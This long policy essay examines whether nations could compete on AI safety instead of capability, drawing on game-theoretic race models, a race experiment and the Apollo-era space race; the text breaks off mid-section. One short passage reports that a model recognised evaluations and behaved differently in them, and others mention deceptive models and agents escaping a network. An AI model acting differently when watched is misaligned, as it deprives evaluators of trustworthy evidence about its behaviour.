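# Can Nations Compete on AI Safety Instead of AI Capability?

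## What it would mean to compete on safety

Competition on AI safety means that states could try to outdo one another in making AI safe, and not only in making it powerful. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column by Catherine Thorbecke published on 1 December 2026, argued for it. Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen the month before, and their talks on AI had produced little beyond agreement that people should keep control of the technology. Thorbecke expected more from self-interest than from any accord, and wrote that if America and China insist on competing, there are worse contests than seeing who can bring powerful AI under control first.

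States now compete on AI capability, meaning what a system can do, whether or not it does so safely. Much less goes to safety spending, which is money or staff meant to lower the risk from AI through testing, monitoring and research on alignment (getting systems to pursue what people want from them). Could rivalry between states move more of their money and talent into safety and change what they do, or would they just relabel capability spending as safety spending?

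### Why a race makes AI less safe

Safety work uses time, staff and computing power that a developer could put into capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a developer who ignores safety can build a powerful system sooner than one who does not, so a race that everyone badly wants to win leaves less time and money for safety research. Some officials accept this tradeoff openly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, cites the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI into a range of military systems and held that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson add that a race also gives companies an excuse, since a lab that never cared much about testing can now cite competition with China as its reason for neglecting it.

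The pressure is worse between states, because what matters is the gap between their capabilities. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability multiplied by a factor for the intensity of the rivalry. By that measure, a state that pauses to make its systems safer becomes less secure for as long as its rival keeps advancing, however much safer those systems become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same trade-off and predicts that it will be most severe where a government believes other countries are not taking comparable measures. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in an idealised race, where players who lagged chose the unsafe option more often. Within one country, a regulator can hold every company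 to the same rule, but no regulator has that authority over the United States and China.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that there is an AI race to win, because AI has no finish line and know-how spreads. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had one four months later. They want the United States to define leadership as having AI that is more useful, reliable and safe as well as more capable, which is close to Thorbecke's proposal. If they are right that know-how spreads, safety methods should spread too, which would be welcome.

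### Safety as a shared good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it, as with clean air. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI safety, with reservations. A published method for catching a deceptive model works just as well in Beijing after a lab in San Francisco has adopted it. An AI agent, a system that can run code and use other software on its own, may escape one company's network and do damage through software used worldwide, so whoever contains it also protects people who contributed nothing. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, University of Technology Sydney, 2026) bases its case for narrow cooperation on this common interest in containment, which requires no trust between the two governments.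 *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports Chinese experts saying more bluntly that the winner of the race would still have to live with the risks.

Public goods are hard to fund because everyone waits for someone else to pay. Suppose a testing programme costs $6 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected harm worldwide, $4 billion of it in the state that pays. The world would gain, but that state would be $2 billion worse off, so it does not pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that this problem may be worst for exploratory safety research, since its costs come early and its results spill over to everybody. A very large state may be an exception. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with so much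 at stake that they provide a public good whatever others do. In the example, a state facing $7 billion of the harm would fund the programme alone.

So states will probably spend too little on safety, because other countries share the benefits. But that sharing also means a country loses unusually little by falling behind in a safety contest. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a reliable way to align powerful models, American laboratories can use it too, and Americans are safer for it. If the same laboratory builds a much more capable model and keeps it, Americans get nothing from it. Rivals have acted on this difference before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could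 Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) discusses how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification during the Cold War.

But if a state loses little by falling behind on safety, it may also gain little by leading, so a safety race needs some reward for the leader. This report uses "safety prize" to mean whatever a state gains by leading in safety, be it prestige, sales, influence or protection. In the example above, prestige and sales worth $3 billion would tip the decision, since the state would then get $7 billion for spending $6 billion. The rival would get its share of the protection without paying.

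This reasoning has two limits. First, some spending is dual-use, meaning it raises both safety and capability, so a state that falls behind on it also falls behind in the capability race. Second, rivalry helps some kinds of safety more than others. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that need one breakthrough, such as a better method of proving that a program behaves as specified, from goods that depend on the weakest performer, such as disease control. Rivalry among the leaders suits the first kind, because it doesn't matter who makes the breakthrough. It does much less for protections that are only as strong as the most careless developer makes them.

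### Where a safety prize could come from

Prestige is a state's standing in the eyes of other states, and states may pursue it for its own sake. Singapore is a small example. In May 2026 it hosted a conference on AI safety research priorities, and the resulting agenda lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The organisers' stated aim was to raise investment in safety research, but the document is called the Singapore Consensus, and few cities of that size get American and Chinese developers to work on a common text. States have to compete for prestige because it is relative, and none would stand out if every state led in safety. Its weakness is that it depends on what an audience can see, and conferences are more visible than good data-centre security.

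Markets could reward safety if buyers wanted it and could recognise it. Bengio and colleagues name doubts about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, so a country whose companies could show that their agents were dependable ought to sell more of them. But safety is hard for buyers to recognise. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that when customers cannot find out how likely a product is to fail, or how badly, companies have an incentive to invest too little in safety. Even well-informed customers tend to ignore harm to people who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

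Anthropic has tried to compete for this market prize. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful developer succeeds commercially and so forces its competitors to offer safety too. Amodei has not given up on the strategy but no longer thinks it sufficient, and wants developers to slow the growth of capability as well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf's suspicion is reasonable, but even taken at face value, Amodei's essay weakens the case for the market prize, because few people have more reason than Amodei to say that competing on safety is enough.

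Self-protection is the simplest motive. Thorbecke's example is Beijing, where officials publicly dismiss talk of existential danger as American fearmongering but have little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten the Communist Party's grip on power. This motive applies even without an audience, a buyer or a rival. A government that guards itself against runaway AI is therefore not competing with anyone, and may be content to let its rivals do the research. It may also care more about threats to itself than about threats to the public.

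### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

To compete on safety, states would need a way to measure who is ahead. They could compete on inputs, meaning the budgets and staff they commit to safety. Governments can announce these within days and compare them across borders, but the figures don't show whether the spending improved safety.

Nations could compete on outputs instead, such as published methods, tests, and evaluations by safety institutes, which are government bodies that test frontier models (the most capable models of the day) and study their risks. Outputs are better evidence because an outsider can read a method or rerun a test, but they don't show that safety has improved in practice. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Developers had these methods and did not use them, so a state could lead in published research while its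 companies kept having accidents.

People want better outcomes, above all fewer and smaller accidents, but outcomes are the hardest thing to measure. The worst accidents are rare or have not happened yet, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Even if the risk of a catastrophe were 10 percent a year, a country would have about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. Blame is also hard to assign, because harms can be diffuse, delayed and difficult to trace to a source, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and because a model from one country may cause damage in another. Zhang and Du observe that disclosing a failure helps everyone else but hurts whoever discloses it. Ranking countries by reported accidents would therefore punish the country that looked hardest for them.

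Tests before release, which aim to predict accidents rather than count them, also provide shaky evidence. Bengio and colleagues call AI auditing a developing but immature field, and some models now recognise a test and behave differently in it. When the evaluation group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. For now, states that want to compete on safety will mostly have to compete on inputs and outputs.

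### Four questions for any contest over safety

States have competed before over things other than weapons and wealth. They raced to the moon, faced a private organisation's ranking of how well they secured nuclear material, and pledged to double their research on clean energy. In AI, Europe, Britain, the United States and China have all made moves that could count as competing on safety. The same four questions apply to each case:

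1. Was the spending additional?
2. Could outsiders tell real safety from relabelling?
3. Did rivals match it?
4. Did the capability race slow, continue or speed up?

Spending is additional if it would not have happened without the competition or pledge. Nobody can observe what a government would otherwise have spent, so the best available comparison is usually an earlier budget plan or trend. The state that stood to lose $7 billion would have built its testing programme anyway, so the programme is not additional, even if the state presents it as its entry in an international contest.

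Relabelling means counting existing or capability spending as safety spending. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", the use of safety language for advances in capability, and list the work that makes it possible. Monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capability work, but alignment research and reliability improvements are not. A budget line for "trustworthy AI" could fund either kind of work. Telling which it funds requires verification, meaning ways for an outsider to check that a developer or state is doing what it says. Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators employee-level access is one form of verification.

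Matching matters because a state that spends alone is not competing. When safety is a shared good, a rival can wait and use the results instead of matching the spending. If it matches anyway, it presumably saw a prize that it did not want to lose. Matching does not prove competition, however. A frightening incident could raise safety budgets in both countries at once, and Thorbecke traces the recent safety reports from Chinese AI companies to pressure at home as well as to the debate abroad.

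A state can do well on all of this while the capability race goes on as before. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Safety work may even make the race faster. Thorbecke compares AI without control to a racing car without steering or brakes, which is useless however fast it goes. But good brakes also let a driver take corners faster, and an AI agent that customers trust brings in revenue that buys more computing power. A faster race could still be worthwhile if the risk from each advance fell faster than the number of advances grew, but figures for safety spending cannot show whether that happened.

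## What race models and experiments predict

Economists and political scientists model races as small mathematical games. They specify each player's choices and the value of each outcome, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player could improve on by changing only its own. These games can't provide the real odds of an AI disaster, but they show which assumptions matter and let researchers explore what a safety prize would do before any state offers one.

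### Racing to the Precipice

Many later models start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c minus s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

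A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and the safety-performance tradeoff is mild, meaning that a team gives up little speed or capability for a given gain in safety.

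If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), and if this value is at least 1, every team is completely safe. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero.

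Knowledge of capabilities makes things worse. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it cuts safety if a rival is close behind. This complicates proposals for states to verify each other's safety work, because inspectors will probably learn about a rival's capability too.

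Later work is more favorable to openness. *Information in risky technology races* concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help, at least in the early and uncertain stages of development. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that secrecy hurts. They model two firms that can change speed at any time, so each can hold back on condition that the other does. If a firm can hide its internal models for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In the older model, each team chooses once and can't react afterward. The United States and China have been watching each other for years, so the newer model is probably the better guide to their behavior. Fudenberg and Koh think it may apply to the two countries as well as to firms.

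Armstrong and colleagues' other two levers, enmity and the number of teams, have held up better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that as more firms enter a race, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect building the technology to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway. The model also gives some hope that rivals would match an increase in safety. It is hard for a firm to commit credibly to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, but UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that if one firm can do so, its competitors should slow down too.

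### When better safety knowledge backfires

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how this could happen between states.

Their model has two states and many rounds. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and may move up a level after each round. In every round, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology up to the limit of its knowledge. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race. But a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build understands it poorly and runs a high risk of disaster, while a state that stays one level below its limit runs a low risk. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe, which gives states a reason to wait. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. If there is a disaster,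 both get −1. Enmity is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. If deploying at the limit carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, both states can settle on waiting, and if the laggard catches up, they still deploy only the weaker, safer version. If the risk is between about 17 and 20 percent, they deploy at the limit once they are level. Below about 17 percent, they always deploy at the limit.

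Now suppose researchers cut each deployment's risk from 22 to 16 percent. With the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster works out at about 4 percent before the cut and 17 percent after it, because states that used to wait no longer do. Even a cut to 5 percent, the lowest value the example allows, would leave the chance of disaster slightly higher than it was originally.

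This doesn't happen in every race. If states are already deploying the most dangerous version they have, they can't respond to better safety by becoming more reckless, so the improvement lowers the risk. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals who have been holding back than between bitter ones who haven't. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it can cut the risk substantially, or should first work on making weaker versions of the AI safe, so that states can use those instead.

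I would not want a government to use this as a reason to fund less safety research.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite result. In their model, danger depends on how far the most capable system is beyond a safety threshold that rises steadily as research progresses. The faster the threshold rises, the less growth a firm gives up by staying level with it, and the easier restraint is to sustain. With the profit settings from the paper's charts and a constant hazard of 0.3 per unit of time for any system beyond the threshold, lasting restraint is impossible if safety advances at half the developers' top speed. At nine tenths of top speed, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. But if the hazard grows with the distance from the threshold, racing can persist even when safety advances very fast.

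The results differ because safety research has a different effect in each model. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it makes a dangerous system less dangerous, so states become more willing to use that system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the level of capability that developers can reach without danger, so they lose less by waiting. A national safety programme could have either effect.

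Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high, a laggard that still has a fair chance may take the greatest risks, because a reckless attempt is its best hope. If it catches up, it can be more careful. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries as long as the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research. Similarly, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. When the stakes are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind can't threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has no reason to keep sharing.

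### An illustration with two prizes

In all these models, safety is valuable only because it prevents disasters. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets rivals divide their spending between safety and performance but offers no reward for being the safest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the speed of safety learning as given, as Fudenberg and Koh do. The following illustrative example adds a safety prize and uses invented numbers.

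Two equal states each divide a budget of 1 between capability and safety. Leading in capability is worth V and leading in safety is worth P. A state's chance of each prize is its share of the two states' spending on it, so a state that spends twice as much on safety as its rival has a two-thirds chance of the safety prize. If a state spends s on safety and its rival spends t, its expected reward is:

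V × (1 − s)/(2 − s − t) + P × s/(s + t)

At the best choice of s, a state that moves a little more money into safety gains as much from P as it loses from V. Equal states choose equal amounts, so t = s and the condition becomes P/(4s) = V/(4(1 − s)), which gives s = P/(V + P). If V is 90 and P is 10, each state spends 10 percent of its budget on safety. Capability spending is therefore 10 percent lower than without a safety prize.

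That slowdown comes entirely from the fixed budget. Suppose each state can spend as much as it likes, at a cost of k per unit. It adds capability spending until one more unit would gain it no more than k, which in equilibrium happens at V/(4k). Likewise, it spends P/(4k) on safety. With k = 1, each state spends 22.5 on capability and 2.5 on safety. Doubling the safety prize P from 10 to 20 doubles safety spending to 5 but leaves capability spending at 22.5, because V/(4k) doesn't depend on P.

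Real states are somewhere in between. They can borrow money, but researchers and chips assigned to safety aren't available for capability, so a safety prize might slow the race until the supply of researchers and chips catches up.

In the fixed-budget model, states could also label capability spending as safety spending. If a fraction r of each state's reported safety spending really pays for capability, and the prize depends on reported spending, each state reports a safety share of P/((1 − r)(V + P)). At r = 0.5, each reported unit takes only half a unit from capability, so both states double their reported share to 20 percent. Half of that is capability money, so real safety spending stays at 10 percent. At r = 0.9, they would report their whole budgets as safety spending, and real safety spending would still be 10 percent.

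The outcome is worse if only one state relabels. With r = 0.5 in one state and honest accounts in the other, real safety falls to about 9 percent in both, and the state that relabels has a two-thirds chance of winning the safety prize. Honest states would therefore want verification to protect themselves. They would need to check more than budgets, as the clean-energy pledge will help illustrate. If a safety benchmark mostly tracks capability, they would also need to check more than test scores.

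The example leaves out the shared harm from accidents. If P were zero, its states would spend nothing on safety, whereas real states have some reason to protect themselves. Shared harm would also tempt each state to let the other pay for safety. The example also omits dual-use spending and risk compensation. If better safety made powerful systems more useful, V would rise, and a safety prize could then speed up the race. A rise in V from 90 to 99 would increase capability spending by a tenth when budgets can grow.

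### How people behaved in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested whether people behave as such models predict. Between June 2024 and July 2025, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, as companies racing to develop a technology, and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Every game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

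If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

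From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 58 percent of the time, with a rate of 64 percent in the group whose maximum risk was 10 percent and 56 percent in each of the other two groups. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, choosing Unsafe so often was a poor way to earn money. Over nine rounds, the average game length implied by the rules, two players who always chose Safe would have earned 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could have expected about 7 each.

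Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often in some situations. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means about 57 percent. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern weakened or reversed. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The one-third figure comes from an unplanned analysis, is only just statistically significant, and loses significance when players' first-round choices are left out. The planned tests did not support the researchers' predictions that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful or that attitudes to risk would matter.

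A rival's previous choice was a better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after a rival did so. This suggests that rivals match each other's risk-taking, and perhaps each other's caution too. But the players could see each other's every move on a screen, which states can't do. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one side's accident harms both.

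### Whether self-interest could stop the race

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, and concludes that competition drives alignment down to the bare minimum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant work. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on such AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe.

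In a May 2026 model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1. Losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if some of the benefits spill over. A catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −C, which can be much worse than losing, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

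For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give two thresholds for C, the ratio of how bad a catastrophe is to how good winning is. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state matches the other's choice, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, a state pauses even if its rival races. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would easily put C above 1.6. Verification could provide some of the trust that states would lack in the middle range.

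A smaller prize for winning or more uncertainty about who would win makes a pause easier. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, so the laggard races.

The outcome depends on governments' estimates of C. Roussel and colleagues believe these estimates are rising, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes founded since. This is weak evidence, because governments can sign declarations and open institutes while still racing. Roussel and colleagues accept that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited. Their model also has only two countries, which choose once, and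 neither can choose to keep developing AI but with more care.

Risk compensation appears here too. If better safety methods cut racing's risk from 15 to 5 percent without changing the speed advantage, the threshold for a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to about 6.8. Success in a safety contest could therefore make a moratorium harder to agree on, though also less necessary.

### What safety would cost the United States

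Officials who resist safety rules often assume that making AI safer means giving up much of their country's competitiveness. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, tries to quantify this tradeoff. It starts from an estimate that the United States has ten times China's computing power for AI, equivalent to a lead of one or two years. It considers state bills from California and New York that would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test their models for catastrophic dangers and report what they find.

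The essay estimates that such testing would cost perhaps $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told the author that delay, staff and complexity would bring the full cost closer to 1 percent. Outside audits and tracking the location of chips might add another 1 percent. Together, these costs would shrink a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold, while the essay estimates that selling China advanced American chips could cut it to about twofold.

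Today's modest safety rules may lead to expensive ones. The estimate could also be ten times too low, and several such costs together might decide a close race. Astral Codex Ten accepts both possibilities but argues that chip exports matter far more. It treats rules that burden the schools, hospitals and small companies that use AI as a greater concern, because China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster. It also predicts that China will solve its chip shortage in the 2030s, after which the United States would have less room for delay. However, safety rules that make companies guard their models better would make those models harder for China to steal.

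The 1 to 2 percent figure depends heavily on the cost of training. If a model cost $1 billion to train, the same $25 million of testing would be 2.5 percent of that, before counting any delays. More importantly, these rules are cheap partly because they require little. A developer can test a model, report a danger and still release the model. Slowing the growth of capability, as Amodei proposes, would use up much more of the lead, and the essay doesn't estimate how much.

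Even so, the United States may have more room than its officials suggest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urges Washington to put safety first, both on its own and with others. Most of the models above assume two rivals who want the same prize equally. If China wants it less, the United States could spend well over 1 or 2 percent on safety without endangering its lead.

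## The moon race as a contest for prestige

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later, in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), President Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a trip around the moon, or a rocket that would land there, with or without a person on board. Failing those, he wanted any other programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked what it would cost and whether people were working on existing programmes 24 hours a day, but not what anyone would learn on the moon.

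### Picking a race America could win

The Soviet Union led in space because it had bigger rockets. The engineer von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, wrote that the latest Soviet rocket could put 14,000 pounds into orbit, which gave the Soviets a good chance of launching the first space laboratory. But a crewed moon landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful, which neither country had, so von Braun thought the United States had an excellent chance of landing first. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, likewise named a landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could come out ahead. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress for a moon landing, the largest feat on his list, although he had wanted the smallest one that would put the country ahead.

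In a private meeting taped in November 1962, NASA's administrator, James Webb, argued for a broad programme that would make the United States pre-eminent in space. Kennedy replied, "I'm not that interested in space," and said that only coming from behind to beat the Soviets could justify such spending.

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Annual funding grew tenfold in the first few years, and NASA's staff grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964 (Dreier 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA's Budget Is Huge (When It's Really Tiny)* reports that NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 percent in 1966. The same share today would be about $300 billion a year, roughly the inflation-adjusted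 cost of the whole Apollo program.

### How a new contest gains acceptance

Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, distinguishes prestige races from arms races. In an arms race, a secret weapon can protect a country, and two rivals with equal forces can both feel secure. In a prestige race, an achievement helps a state only if others know about it, and a leading state usually wants to be seen as superior. A feat that earns prestige therefore has to be public, hard for others to repeat and easy for non-experts to understand.

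Kennedy complained about an achievement that failed this test. At the 1962 meeting he mentioned a $125 million scientific instrument at Stanford that supposedly made America first in the world, but he couldn't remember what it was. It was a linear accelerator, a machine for studying subatomic particles. "That's wonderful, but nobody knows anything about it!" he said. A better method for detecting deception in an AI model would probably get the same reception.

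Political scientists often explain such contests with social identity theory, a psychological theory that people want their groups to compare well with others. Larson and Shevchenko's *Status Seekers* (2010) applies it to states. A state that wants higher standing can imitate the leading states in the hope of joining them, challenge them at what they do best, or seek recognition in a new area. Imitation makes sense if the leaders admit newcomers, and a challenge if their position looks weak. A state that can neither join nor overtake them has the most reason to try something new. Larson and Shevchenko's earlier article, *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003), explains Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy this way. As the Soviet Union retreated militarily in the late 1980s, Gorbachev promoted principles for a new world order that could win it another kind of standing.

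A country can gain prestige in a new area, such as AI safety, only if other countries agree that achievement there counts. In *Prestige Matters*, Larson and Shevchenko describe how Russia tried to gain standing as America's partner against terrorism after September 2001. It shared intelligence and accepted American bases in Central Asia. But the United States did not treat Russia as an equal, and the partnership soon broke down. If China offered the world its safety research and the United States dismissed it as propaganda, China would have less reason to continue.

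The United States could have dismissed Soviet space successes too, and President Eisenhower nearly did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. But both governments were competing for allies, and the Soviet successes impressed people abroad. In a 1961 poll for the US government, 78 percent of Britons said the Soviets led in space and 7 percent said the Americans did. In France the figures were 80 and 2 percent.

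Space was also tied to things that already conferred status. In *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, Freedman (2025) argues that a new status symbol catches on most easily when people can attach it to an old one, and that great powers have long measured themselves by wealth, technology and weapons. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a bomb to another continent, so its military value was already clear. Freedman expects clean energy to gain status in the same way, more through expensive new technology than through burning less fuel. AI safety might follow that pattern. A government could probably win more admiration for an impressive system that keeps AI agents under control than for deciding not to train a dangerous model, even if the decision made people safer.

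The moon then gave the contest a clear finish line. By 1962 the United States had launched two or three times as many satellites as the Soviet Union, but Kennedy complained that nobody believed it was ahead. Comparing satellites, boosters and scientific results required expertise, whereas anyone could tell who had landed on the moon. People who want an Apollo programme for AI safety would need to find a feat as easy to recognise.

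Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, criticises the usual approach to status for applying findings about individuals to states as if states were people. Apollo partly supports this criticism. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviets, Webb wanted a broader space programme, and members of Congress wanted contracts for their districts. Status theory explains Kennedy's choice better than it explains why Congress kept funding Apollo.

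### Missiles multiplied anyway

Freedman calls the space race the emblematic case of states seeking status without violence. If it had also replaced part of the arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union should have built fewer missiles as they spent more on space. The table compares NASA's share of federal spending, from US budget records, with the numbers of intercontinental ballistic missiles that the International Institute for Strategic Studies published at the time.

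| Year | American missiles | Soviet missiles | NASA's share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 63 | 50 | 0.8% |
| 1963 | 424 | 100 | 2.3% |
| 1965 | 854 | 270 | 4.3% |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 460 | 3.4% |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,050 | 2.3% |

The Soviet figure for 1961 is too high, since American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers by that September. But the trend is clear. America's missile force grew about seventeenfold while the country was building Apollo, and stopped growing as NASA's share of the budget fell. The Soviet force more than doubled in the two years before the moon landing. Even in 1965, the United States spent about ten times as much on defense as on NASA, going by Barnhart's figure of 43.3 percent of the budget for defense.

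One reason is that missiles brought prestige as well as protection. A Moscow Times review (2025) of Sergey Radchenko's history of Soviet foreign policy describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev saw nuclear weapons as a shortcut to greatness for an economically backward country. Losing a race to the moon gave Moscow no reason to abandon those weapons.

Early space rockets served both military and space programs. The Soviets launched Sputnik on an R-7, which they had designed as an intercontinental missile, and used a version of it for Gagarin. American astronauts first reached orbit on converted Atlas and Titan II missiles. Apollo had less military use, because its Saturn V rocket was far larger than any warhead required. By then the US Air Force was also moving to solid-fuel missiles, which it could launch at short notice, while the Saturn V burned liquid fuel. Much of the spending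 on the early space race was therefore dual-use, and much less of the spending on Apollo was, but separating space rockets from missiles did not reduce the number of missiles.

A different space programme did help to limit missiles. From 1960 the United States photographed Soviet territory from secret Corona satellites, and both countries later relied on satellites to count each other's missile launchers. This allowed them to freeze the number of launchers in 1972, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, without letting inspectors in. Corona did more for arms control than the moon landing, but it brought the United States no public prestige because almost nobody knew about it.

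### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside an Apollo spacecraft at Cape Kennedy when a fire broke out and killed all three. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inward, and pressure from the fire held it shut.

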